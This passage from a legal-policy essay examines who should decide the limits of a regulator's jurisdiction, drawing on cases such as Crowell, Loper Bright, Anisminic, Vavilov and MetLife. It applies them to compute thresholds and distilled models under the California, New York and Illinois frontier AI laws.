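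Expertise also supports only part of the majority's conclusion. The FCC knew far more than a judge about how long it takes to process a mast application, which is a good reason to accept 90 days instead of 80 or 100, but it had no special insight into whether Congress meant to leave the matter to the courts. Likewise, the hypothetical AI regulator's engineers can say whether the distilled model performs as well as larger ones, and a court should hesitate before disagreeing. But if the statute also excluded "medical devices" and a hospital used the model to read scans, the engineers' test results would be little help in interpreting the exclusion.

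### Canada and the boundary between two bodies

Canadian courts once tried to keep jurisdictional questions separate from other questions, and the category became very broad. According to the Alberta Law Review article *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov*, a 1970 ruling gave rise to a concept of "jurisdictional error" under which an official could lose all authority over a case by misreading a statute or overlooking a single factor. Scalia feared something close to this would happen in the United States.

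Canadian courts no longer treat "matters of true jurisdiction" as a distinct category, as Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions* reports. The change came in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), where the Supreme Court of Canada reset how courts review official decisions of every kind. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who were secretly working for Russian intelligence, and an official cancelled his citizenship under an exception for the children of people employed by foreign governments. Courts now normally ask whether a decision is reasonable, and look at the official's reasoning as well as the outcome.

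Two of the nine judges thought even this approach left courts too much room to replace experts' decisions, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's brief on the case. But reasonableness review can be demanding. The Court found the official's interpretation unreasonable, and Vavilov kept his citizenship.

The Court kept some questions for judges to decide for themselves, including constitutional questions, points of law important to the whole legal system, and the boundary between two administrative bodies. Deference cannot work in boundary disputes. Suppose a privacy regulator and an AI regulator both claim authority over the distilled model. Each has a reasonable interpretation of its own statute, and one orders the developer to delete its training records while the other orders it to keep them. A court that deferred to both would leave the developer unable to comply. Someone other than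 the regulators has to choose between them, and their expertise doesn't settle the matter because each is an expert in its own field.

### When the losing side refuses

When an international court and a state disagree over jurisdiction, or two courts each claim the last word, there may be no third party to decide between them. The limit on a final ruling is then the possibility that the losing side will not obey it.

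Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction would no longer cover disputes with Central American states. But when it accepted that jurisdiction in 1946, it had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. In November 1984 the Court held that the United States was bound by the notice period and that the case could go ahead. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 and in October gave notice that it was withdrawing its general acceptance altogether.

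As with Guatemala, leaving did not end the case. The Court ruled against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government. The United States still used the Court in 1987, when it sued Italy under a treaty between the two countries. But it has not renewed its general acceptance, so a state now needs some other basis to sue it, such as a treaty clause.

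In a European Union dispute, by contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the EU Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's powers. The bank had bought more than two trillion euros of government bonds under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), and German claimants argued that this exceeded its power over monetary policy. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2018. In May 2020 the German court held that the Court of Justice had reviewed the programme so superficially that the ruling itself exceeded EU powers and did not bind Germany. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its aims.

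The European Central Bank discussed those effects at its June meeting and let the German central bank pass documents to the government and parliament. In July the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the constitutional court rejected an attempt to enforce its judgment further. That June the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law. It closed them in December, after the German government formally recognised the authority of the Court of Justice and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat. It is unclear how much the promise can achieve, since the government cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule.

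Other courts have since divided over whether to follow the German example. In April 2021 France's highest administrative court refused the French government's request to find that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in its rulings on data retention. In December 2022 the German court itself let the EU's pandemic recovery fund go ahead. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went much further than the German court by holding in 2021 that central provisions of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. The Commission sued Poland, and in December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the Polish tribunal had breached EU law and that irregular appointments meant it was not an independent court.

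Refusal worked as a modest check in the German case. The constitutional court gave reasons, confined its objection to one programme and asked the European Central Bank for a better explanation, which the bank could supply without anyone having to leave the Union or stop buying bonds. The American refusal came closer to a breakdown. The United States did not ask the Court for a narrower ruling that both sides could accept, and its withdrawal did nothing to correct any mistake the Court had made. A state that lost on jurisdiction could still win the case. Guatemala returned to argue against Liechtenstein's claim and won in 1955 on a different ground.

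The Polish case makes refusal harder to defend as a general safeguard. The Polish tribunal, like the German one, said it was defending a national constitution against EU bodies that had exceeded their powers, but its rulings protected changes to the judiciary that the EU court was trying to restrain. A body can therefore use refusal to escape limits on its own power as easily as to enforce limits on another body. Refusal also favours powerful states, because few states can veto a resolution against themselves. If a court rules cautiously to avoid being ignored, it may claim too little authority over powerful states and too much over weak ones.

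### Whether the argument fits a regulator or a company board

A national regulator can hardly argue that its ruling should stand because no higher body exists. The legislature can change the regulator's statute, and a court can usually hear a challenge. If the legislature barred such challenges, the ruling would be final by the legislature's choice, and that choice would need another justification, such as speed or expertise. The argument would better fit an international AI agency if states created one by treaty and gave no court power over it.

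A company safety board also has a higher body, because the company's directors can usually overrule it or change its charter. But the directors may be on one side of the dispute. In the hypothetical case of the internal model, they would be deciding whether "major releases" covers a model that they want their engineers to keep using and would prefer not to submit for review. The board is in a similar position to the commissioners in the *Betsey* case, where British courts existed but had already ruled on the seizure. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let the board's interpretation bind the directors until someone independent can consider it. It is a weaker reason to make the interpretation final, because the company could agree in advance to send such disputes to an outside arbitrator.

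Expertise is a weaker reason to defer to a safety board than to a regulator whose ruling is challenged in court. The FCC knew more about masts than the judges did, but a safety board may well know less about the internal model than the engineers who built it. In any case, whether "release" includes internal use depends on what the charter's drafters meant.

Ignoring the two bodies would also have different consequences. A developer that ignored the regulator would risk a fine, and could raise the question of the regulator's remit in court by contesting it. If the developer ignored its own safety board, the board might be unable to penalize it or sue. The board's members could resign and publicly explain why, if their contracts allowed it.

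## The view that an independent court should decide afresh

In the 1660s, English excise officers could tax "strong wines perfectly made". A winemaker complained that they had taxed his "low" wines, and in 1668 the judge Matthew Hale let him prove to a jury that the wines were not strong. The officers' jurisdiction was limited, so they had no power to tax weak wine. *The Lost World of Jurisdictional and Constitutional Facts* (Goldstein, 2026) traces the rule behind Hale's decision from English cases into American law. An official's ordinary decisions might be final, but a court would decide for itself any fact on which the official's authority depended.

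People who favour fresh review argue that a limit restrains a body only if someone else decides where that limit lies. A court that defers can still reject an unreasonable interpretation, but the body gains everything between the correct interpretation and the broadest reasonable one. Suppose the best reading of "equivalent capability" in the hypothetical AI law covers only models that score as well as larger ones on a set of tests, but the phrase could reasonably be read to cover models that score at least 80 percent as well. Under deference, the regulator could claim power over all the models in between, although the legislature never gave it that power.

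They also argue that fairness requires a neutral judge. A developer who says the law does not apply to it is disputing the regulator's authority, and wants the dispute decided by someone who gains no power by ruling against it. In an 1891 Massachusetts case, health officials had killed a man's horse under a law that let them kill animals infected with glanders, a contagious disease. The owner said the horse had been healthy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a state judge, held that the owner could have a court decide whether the horse had been infected, and did not have to bear the loss just because the officials said it was.

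### Crowell v. Benson

The U.S. Supreme Court took this idea furthest in *Crowell v. Benson* (1932). Knudsen was hurt on a barge in Alabama and claimed compensation from Benson under a federal law for maritime workers. Benson replied that Knudsen had never been his employee. Letus Crowell, an official of the federal compensation agency, heard conflicting evidence and ruled for Knudsen. Benson then went to federal court, where the judge disregarded Crowell's record, heard the witnesses again along with some new ones, and found that Knudsen was not an employee.

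The Supreme Court approved by five votes to three. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes left most facts to the agency, including how badly a worker was hurt and whether he was drunk at the time, and a court would accept the agency's findings if evidence supported them. But a court had to decide, on evidence it heard itself, whether the injury happened on navigable waters and whether the injured person worked for the person he was claiming against, because Congress's power to impose this liability depended on both facts. If officials could settle such facts for good, Hughes argued, "finality as to facts becomes in effect finality in law".

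Justice Louis Brandeis objected that nothing in the Constitution required a second trial, and that long lawsuits favour whoever can afford them. Hughes expected few such trials. The agency had closed almost 139,000 cases in four years, and in mid-1931 only 102 lawsuits seeking review were pending. Employers also had less to gain by stalling, because the law made them keep paying compensation during the lawsuit unless they could show that payment would cause them irreparable damage.

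The rule still faded quickly. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, complained in a letter that employment was no more "jurisdictional" than any other fact on which liability depended. He joined the Court in 1939 and soon warned judges in his opinions not to replace experts' conclusions with their own. Goldstein reports that a leading textbook devoted 51 pages to jurisdictional facts and a related doctrine in 1940 and none by 2011. Some of the old approach survives, most clearly when someone facing deportation claims to be a citizen.

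Goldstein describes a trade in which American agencies accepted stricter procedures for their formal hearings and, in return, courts reviewed their factual findings less closely. An AI regulator would have a weak claim to the same treatment if it ran its tests in private and gave the developer no chance to challenge them.

### Loper Bright and its exception

American courts now decide afresh what a statute means, but they still defer to agencies on most facts. The change came in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring-fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes using their own judgment and may not accept an agency's interpretation merely because the wording is ambiguous. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had dissented in *City of Arlington*, wrote the opinion. He thought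 a dispute about the scope of an agency's own power was perhaps the worst occasion for a court to defer.

An agency's interpretation can still help persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since, or if it draws on facts the agency knows well.

The Court also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion, including the power to define a term. Roberts cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the law leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define by regulation. Other statutes use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases a judge decides where the agency's discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. Goodson (2025) expects agencies with broadly worded statutes to keep wide latitude.

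Two rulings on overtime pay show how this can work. American labour law exempts executives and professionals from overtime rules and lets the labour secretary define who qualifies. In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a rule that people below a minimum salary do not count as executives or professionals. Two months later a Texas judge struck down a new rule that raised the minimum sharply, because he thought salary would largely replace Congress's test, which is based on the work people do.

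Without such a grant, an agency can lose authority over a whole industry. In January 2025 another appeals court decided for itself that internet providers did not offer the kind of service that the Federal Communications Commission could regulate as a common carrier, and it struck down the commission's net neutrality rules. Under the old doctrine, courts had accepted the commission's view that it could not regulate the providers this way, then its view that it could, then its return to the first view. Fresh review at least stopped the commission's jurisdiction from changing with each new administration.

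But courts still defer when they see a question as one of judgment or fact. In May 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court held that judges must give agencies substantial deference over how far to study a project's environmental effects. Mulvey (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, writes that many questions about the new approach remain unsettled, including how courts should police the discretion that Congress grants. Mulvey was counsel in the herring case, so he has reason to want close policing.

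### Britain and Australia

The British Parliament has repeatedly tried to stop courts from reviewing the decisions of public bodies, and judges have resisted. After the Suez crisis of 1956, Egypt took property belonging to Anisminic, a British mining company, and an Egyptian body later bought the property. Egypt paid Britain compensation, which the Foreign Compensation Commission shared out among people who had lost property. The commission rejected Anisminic's claim because the Egyptian buyer, which it treated as the company's "successor in title", was not British. A statute barred any court from questioning the commission's determinations.

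The House of Lords ruled for Anisminic in December 1968 by three votes to two. The majority thought the buyer's nationality was irrelevant when the original owner made the claim. The commission had gone outside its remit by relying on nationality, so it had made no real determination for the statute to protect. Lord Wilberforce asked what purpose a limit on a tribunal's powers could have if the same statute let the tribunal safely exceed it.

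Parliament chose stronger words for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services. *Privacy International in Supreme Court* (obiterj, 2019) quotes the clause, which shields the tribunal's decisions from the courts, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". The tribunal had ruled that a single warrant could authorise hacking a broad class of computers, and the campaign group Privacy International wanted a court to review that ruling. The Court of Appeal held that the clause prevented such a review.

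The Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, by four votes to three. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment R (Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), the majority presumed that Parliament did not mean to exclude the High Court, and treated a decision based on any legal error as no decision at all. Lord Sumption dissented, arguing that the rule of law was satisfied because the tribunal was itself a judicial body. This is a serious objection, because the tribunal's judges had no obvious stake in a broad reading of the warrant power. But when the High Court considered the warrants in 2021, it rejected the tribunal's interpretation, which shows that even a neutral tribunal can make a mistake that only a second court will catch.

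Parliament enacted a narrower restriction on court review in the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022. The Upper Tribunal hears appeals from a lower tribunal on matters such as immigration and welfare benefits, and the Act stops other courts from reviewing most of the Upper Tribunal's refusals of permission to appeal. It also provides that no error made in reaching such a refusal takes the tribunal outside its powers, which counters the reasoning in *Anisminic*. But a court can still review whether the tribunal had a valid application before it, whether the right members sat, and whether they acted in bad faith or with fundamental unfairness. Parliament got most of the finality it wanted by listing these questions for the courts to decide, and the Court of Appeal accepted the bar in 2023.

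Australia's High Court considered a technical boundary in *City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000). A company wanted to expand a waste treatment plant in South Australia. Planning rules classed a plant as "special industry" if its fumes, smells or discharges might harm or offend the neighbours, and a special industry needed the local council's agreement. The state's planning commission treated the plant as general industry and approved the expansion without that agreement. The council sued, and the trial judge found, after hearing evidence, that the plant was a special industry. An appeal court thought he should have deferred to the commission.

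The High Court held that the judge was right to decide the question himself. It declined to adopt the American doctrine of deference, but said a judge could give weight to the commission's view, depending on its expertise, its evidence and the reasons it gave. The case also shows that courts can offer a remedy when a regulator claims too little jurisdiction. The commission had left a plant outside the stricter rules, and a council, not the company, asked the court to bring it back in.

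### How MetLife escaped designation

AI laws could let a regulator name individual companies as subject to its rules, as American financial law already does. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the treasury secretary. The council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. One ground for doing so is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the country's financial stability.

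The Council explained in 2012 how it would apply this test. It would first look for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It would then assess them on six factors. It would use a company's size, its links to other firms and how easily others could replace its services to judge how much damage its distress would do. It would use the company's borrowing, access to cash and existing supervision to judge how vulnerable it was to distress.

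In December 2014 the Council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer, by nine votes to one. The Council's independent insurance expert cast the dissenting vote. The Council argued that MetLife's distress could spread through losses to the firms that dealt with it and through a rushed sale of its assets. MetLife sued in January 2015.

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled the designation on 30 March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). She found that the Council had ignored or abandoned two of its own definitions. It had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and asked what would follow. It had also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to damage the wider economy, but it added up other firms' possible losses without showing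 that they would cause such damage. The Council could change its approach, but it had to explain why. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) notes that Collyer also faulted the Council for not weighing the costs of designation. MetLife lost its other arguments.

Congress had told courts to ask only whether a designation was arbitrary and capricious, so Collyer did not review MetLife's afresh or decide whether the company threatened the financial system. She compared the Council's reasons with its published method, which a judge can do without being an expert in insurance. An AI regulator that designates a company could lose in the same way.

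Later changes to the Council's guidance showed the limits of such a victory. In 2019 the Council added the likelihood of distress and the costs of designation to its guidance, and in 2023, under a different president, it removed both. If a court only holds a regulator to its own method, the regulator can still move the boundary of its jurisdiction by rewriting that method, and supporters of fresh review want to take that control away.

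The ruling came 15 months after the designation. American Banker's *Court Strikes Down MetLife's Systemically Risky Label* called it "surprisingly swift", because Collyer had heard oral argument only seven weeks earlier. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, more than three years after the designation, so no appeals court ever ruled on the designation itself. MetLife had begun reorganising before any court ruled on whether the designation was lawful. In January 2016, it announced that it would separate much of its American retail business, partly to avoid the extra capital requirements it expected designation to bring.

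### Expertise, speed and labels

Critics of fresh review doubt that judges know enough to draw technical boundaries. When the Supreme Court heard the herring case, Justice Elena Kagan used a future AI law as an example. She suggested that Congress would know it could not foresee how the technology would develop, and would rather have experts than judges fill the gaps. In her dissent she asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", which decides the rules a drug must follow. The drug regulator requires more than 40 amino acids, and it is hard to see how a judge would choose between 40 and 50.

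Roberts answered that courts had handled technical statutes for decades before they began deferring to agencies, and that they could draw on the agency's experience. Hughes noted in *Crowell* that courts of equity and admiralty had also long used assessors and other specialists to work out matters such as damages. In the case of the distilled model, a judge could appoint a neutral expert to run tests that both sides had agreed on. That would help more with a dispute about the results than with one about which tests mattered. Kagan's objection is strongest where a statute calls for an exact line and gives no reason to prefer one figure over another. A legislature that foresees this can expressly let the regulator choose the figure.

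Speed is a harder problem, since an AI developer can replace its best model more than once in 15 months. But legislatures can make courts move faster. In April 2024, Congress passed a law to force the sale or ban of TikTok and sent all challenges straight to one appeals court. That court ruled in December, and the Supreme Court issued the final ruling in January 2025, less than nine months after the law passed. The dispute was mainly about constitutional law, so a case that needed new tests of a model might take longer.

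Temporary orders can reduce the harm of waiting, as the continued payments did under the compensation law in *Crowell*. An AI law could require the regulator to get a judge's permission to delay a release for more than a few weeks, although the judge would have to guess which side would win.

In *City of Arlington*, Scalia warned that challengers would call every question jurisdictional, and that warning applies here too. Courts have also applied the label too broadly, especially when they could correct only jurisdictional errors. Goldstein cites an old ruling that officials had no jurisdiction to make a man support his son's widow, because they had not first found that her own father was unable to. Even the line drawn in *Crowell* is debatable, because Hughes had the court decide whether the worker was an employee but let the agency decide whether drunkenness alone caused the injury, though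 the law did not cover such injuries.

After *Loper Bright*, calling a question of law jurisdictional makes little difference in the United States, because judges decide all legal questions afresh. The label still matters for questions of fact, and for those the British Act of 2022 offers a better solution than a general theory of jurisdiction. A legislature could list the few facts that a court must decide for itself, such as the number of training operations, and leave the rest to the regulator. Developers would then gain nothing by calling every disputed test result jurisdictional.

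### Reading "equivalent capability"

A court reviewing the regulator's claim over the distilled model would first have to decide what the model must be equivalent to. Models above the threshold of 10^26 operations differ widely. If matching the weakest of them were enough, one developer who wasted 10^26 operations on a mediocre model could bring hundreds of smaller models under the law. If a model had to match the strongest, the phrase would cover almost no smaller models. A judge would probably look for something like a typical model above the threshold.

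The date of the comparison could matter even more. As training methods improve, a model trained with 4×10^25 operations may outperform one trained with 10^26 when the law passed. Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when the legislature enacts it, but a phrase with a fixed meaning can refer to a changing group, as "the world's tallest buildings" does. The court would therefore have to consider what the law was for. If the legislature wanted to control dangerous abilities, it makes sense to compare the distilled model with models from the year the law passed, since a model does not become safer when others overtake it. If it wanted to supervise only the few leading developers, current models are the better comparison.

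Suppose the court decides to compare the distilled model with typical models from the year the law passed, and it matches them on 17 of 20 tests. The regulator thinks this is enough for equivalence, but the developer disagrees. An American judge would probably accept the test scores if the regulator had measured them properly. Whether the three failures rule out equivalence is harder to classify. It looks like a question of law if the answer would apply to every model, and more like a question of fact if it depends on what those three tests measured. A judge following *Enfield* could avoid having to classify it by hearing both sides' experts and deciding the whole question, giving the regulator's view more weight if the regulator had published its methods and reasons.

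The legislature could prevent much of this argument by adding "as the regulator defines by rule". The regulator could then choose the tests, the date and the passing score before anyone trained a model. Judging by the overtime cases, it could probably count the cost of training a model as one sign of capability, but could not replace capability with cost as the test. It also could not define "equivalent" as half as capable. And if it promised 20 tests but ran only 12 without explaining why, it could lose in court, as the Council lost to MetLife, even if the model was as capable as the regulator claimed.

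## The view that the boundary should be fixed in advance

Supporters of fixed boundaries want legislatures to write limits that can be applied without testing a model. If the legislature deleted the words "and others of equivalent capability" from the hypothetical AI law and kept only the threshold of 10^26 operations, the distilled model, trained with 4×10^25, would fall outside the law, and nobody would need to run a test to know it.

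The main attraction of fixing the boundary in advance is predictability. A developer can work out how much computation it will use before paying for training, but it can only discover the model's capabilities afterwards. California's legislature took this into account in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, anyone proposing new definitions for the law must consider whether developers could tell before training that it would apply to them, how simple the answer would be, and whether outsiders could verify it.

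A compute threshold set in statute also treats two developers that each use 2×10^26 operations the same way, even if one has better lawyers or friends in government. Companies have less reason to lobby the regulator, because its officials cannot change the threshold to exempt them. By contrast, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which designated MetLife as systemically important, could rewrite its own guidance and did so twice in four years as presidents changed.

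### The same two numbers in three states

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. A general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than that number. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model's successful attempts).

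Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

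Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The governor signed that law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, has the same $500 million threshold as the other two states.

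New York's original boundary was more complicated. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act first combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it also covered some distilled models if they cost more than $5 million to train and had "similar capabilities" to the larger model. The amended act has neither provision. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in all three states, but it also removed the only clause in any of these laws that dealt directly with distillation.

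Even the simplified definitions require some judgment. A frontier model must be trained on "a broad data set" and suit a wide range of tasks. A company that used 2×10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA and protein sequences could argue that its data was too narrow to meet this definition, and a court would have to decide whether it was.

### Who may change the line

None of the three states lets an agency reset the threshold on its own. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any change, and that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions directly.

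In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue an annual report recommending changes, starting in 2028. The office can also make rules to implement the act, which probably lets it specify how developers should count operations but not lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the state's emergency management agency would recommend changes starting in 2029.

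California nearly took a different approach. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a broader safety bill. The official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* states that a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have had to update the definition of a "covered model" by regulation every year from 2027. The agency would therefore have had the power to change the law's reach, not merely to interpret it. (The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) claims that the final draft had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment, which is hard to square with the digest.)

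Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but not because of that power. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports that Newsom objected that the bill targeted all large models whatever their risk, instead of risky models of any size. The experts he then asked for advice wanted thresholds "to be flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*. SB 53 kept the size threshold and made it harder to update than SB 1047 would have.

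### The developer does the counting

The state's jurisdiction over a developer depends on how much computation the developer used in training, which usually only the developer knows. No official in these states designates the companies that the law covers, so each developer adds up its own operations, makes the first decision about whether the law applies, and files the required documents or doesn't. The attorney general can sue a developer that seems to have got it wrong, and a court would then decide.

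An outsider would struggle to check that ruling for a model near the line. Suppose an investigator learns that a company ran 30,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would have performed 2.6×10^26 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The law applies if they ran at 40 percent of full speed, for a total of 1.04×10^26, but not if they ran at 35 percent, for a total of 9.1×10^25. The investigator could settle the matter with the company's logs, provided everyone agreed on what to count. Engineers sometimes have chips repeat a calculation to save memory, for example, and the statutes do not specify whether the repeats count.

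The reporting duties do little to help the investigator. New York requires developers to disclose a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and the developer's owners and addresses, but not the computation used. The new office could ask for that figure. But only a large frontier developer has to file a disclosure statement, so a company that puts its own total at 9×10^25 would have nothing to file. The Illinois audits have the same gap, because they apply only to developers that already count as large.

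Other people may notice an undercount. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and a rival could spot a missing name. An employee could also report the company. But in the engrossed Illinois text, the ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers, so an employee who mistakenly reported an undercount might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law for protection.

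The penalties are modest too. In New York, failing to file a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" category. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of other duties, such as the duty to publish a risk plan.

A legislature could close much of the gap by requiring anyone who uses more than 10^25 operations to report the total and keep the logs, with no other duties until 10^26. The regulator would then know about totals just below 10^26, but it would still need someone independent of the company to check the figures. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended independent testing throughout training and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also suggested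 that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire their own. The month before, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes 10^26 / *r*^*t* after *t* years, while a threshold fixed in advance stays the same.

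Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes SB 53's clear scope but warns about this drift, using an estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. That rate is probably too slow for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months.

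The table shows how much computation a developer would need to match a model that took 10^26 operations at the start.

| Rate of improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold every 16 months | 5.9×10^25 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 |
| Threefold every year | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Sixfold every year | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 7.7×10^22 |

The sixfold rate is slightly above the fast end of that interval and may not last. After four years at that rate, a developer could match the original model with about a quarter of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. But the study's data end in 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so the current rate could be outside the interval. The study also measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a dangerous skill,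 such as finding software flaws, could fall faster or slower.

Even the threefold rate would matter to the hypothetical regulator, because after about ten months a developer could use 4×10^25 operations to match a model at the threshold without distillation.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more developers will cross it as chips improve and companies spend more. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 would be well behind the leading models of the time.

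A legislature worried about dangerous abilities should lower the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but one that wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise it as computation becomes cheaper. California's statute leans towards the second aim, because it directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". If the department follows that instruction, it may recommend a higher threshold just as smaller models gain the abilities that worried the legislature.

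### Capability that the count misses

Under the three state laws, the distilled model would fall below the threshold unless its developer also had to count some of the larger model's computation. Counting the computation that produced the training text would make little difference. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each word or word fragment it writes. If the larger model used a trillion weights to write a trillion words, that would take about 2×10^24 operations, and the distilled model's total would rise only from 4×10^25 to 4.2×10^25. Counting the larger model's own training would put the distilled model over the threshold, along with every other model that learned from the larger one, including some small enough to run on a phone.

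New York's original clause avoided that result by setting a $5 million minimum and requiring "similar capabilities". The capabilities requirement would have raised much the same argument as the hypothetical law's "equivalent capability". Without such a clause, a company that has trained a frontier model must publish a report on it but does not have to publish one on a distilled version, even if most customers use the distilled version.

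Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when people run it, letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. The state laws count reinforcement learning after the main training run, but not the operations a finished model performs for its users. A developer could stay below the threshold by stopping training at 9×10^25 operations, then make up some of the lost performance when the model is used. Counting this computation too would make the total less predictable, since it would depend on what customers did after the release.

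There is a different gap when companies split the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and another downloads them and adds 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The resulting model took 1.1×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. Neither company meets that condition, so on the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer.

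New York and Illinois partly anticipate this by treating a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person. That should catch two companies that planned the split together, but not a second company that found the weights online. To show that two companies acted in concert, the attorney general would need their emails and contracts, and a judge would have to interpret them.

### Revenue lines and regular reviews

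Supporters of fixed boundaries can reply that a statute could use a revenue threshold as well as a computation threshold. Revenue is easier to verify than computation because large companies already produce accounts for investors and tax authorities. A revenue threshold would also let a legislature lower the computation threshold without imposing heavy duties on small developers.

The state laws impose the heavier duties only on developers that exceed both thresholds. Requiring a second threshold can only shrink the group of large developers, so it doesn't bring in a distilled model. It also exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains a huge model and sells nothing. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, and if exceeding either the computation or the spending threshold were enough, the law could also cover a rich company whose models all fell just below 10^26.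 Companies would then have an incentive to classify research costs as something else, although accountants and tax officials have long experience with such disputes.

The other reply is to review the thresholds on a schedule, as the states plan to do. But the thresholds can change only as fast as the legislature acts. If California's department recommends a change by 1 January 2027 and the Legislature passes it that year, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the threefold rate, developers could use a third of the computation to match a model at the recommended threshold. The Legislature could also ignore the recommendation.

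A legislature could instead write the adjustment into the statute, for example by dividing the threshold by three every year. If computation needs fell sixfold a year, the adjusted threshold would be four times too high after two years, while a fixed threshold would be 36 times too high. If needs halved every 16 months, the adjusted threshold would be about three times too low after two years, and a fixed one nearly three times too high. The automatic adjustment therefore does far better if progress is fast and slightly worse if it is slow, but someone would still have to check the rate and correct it.

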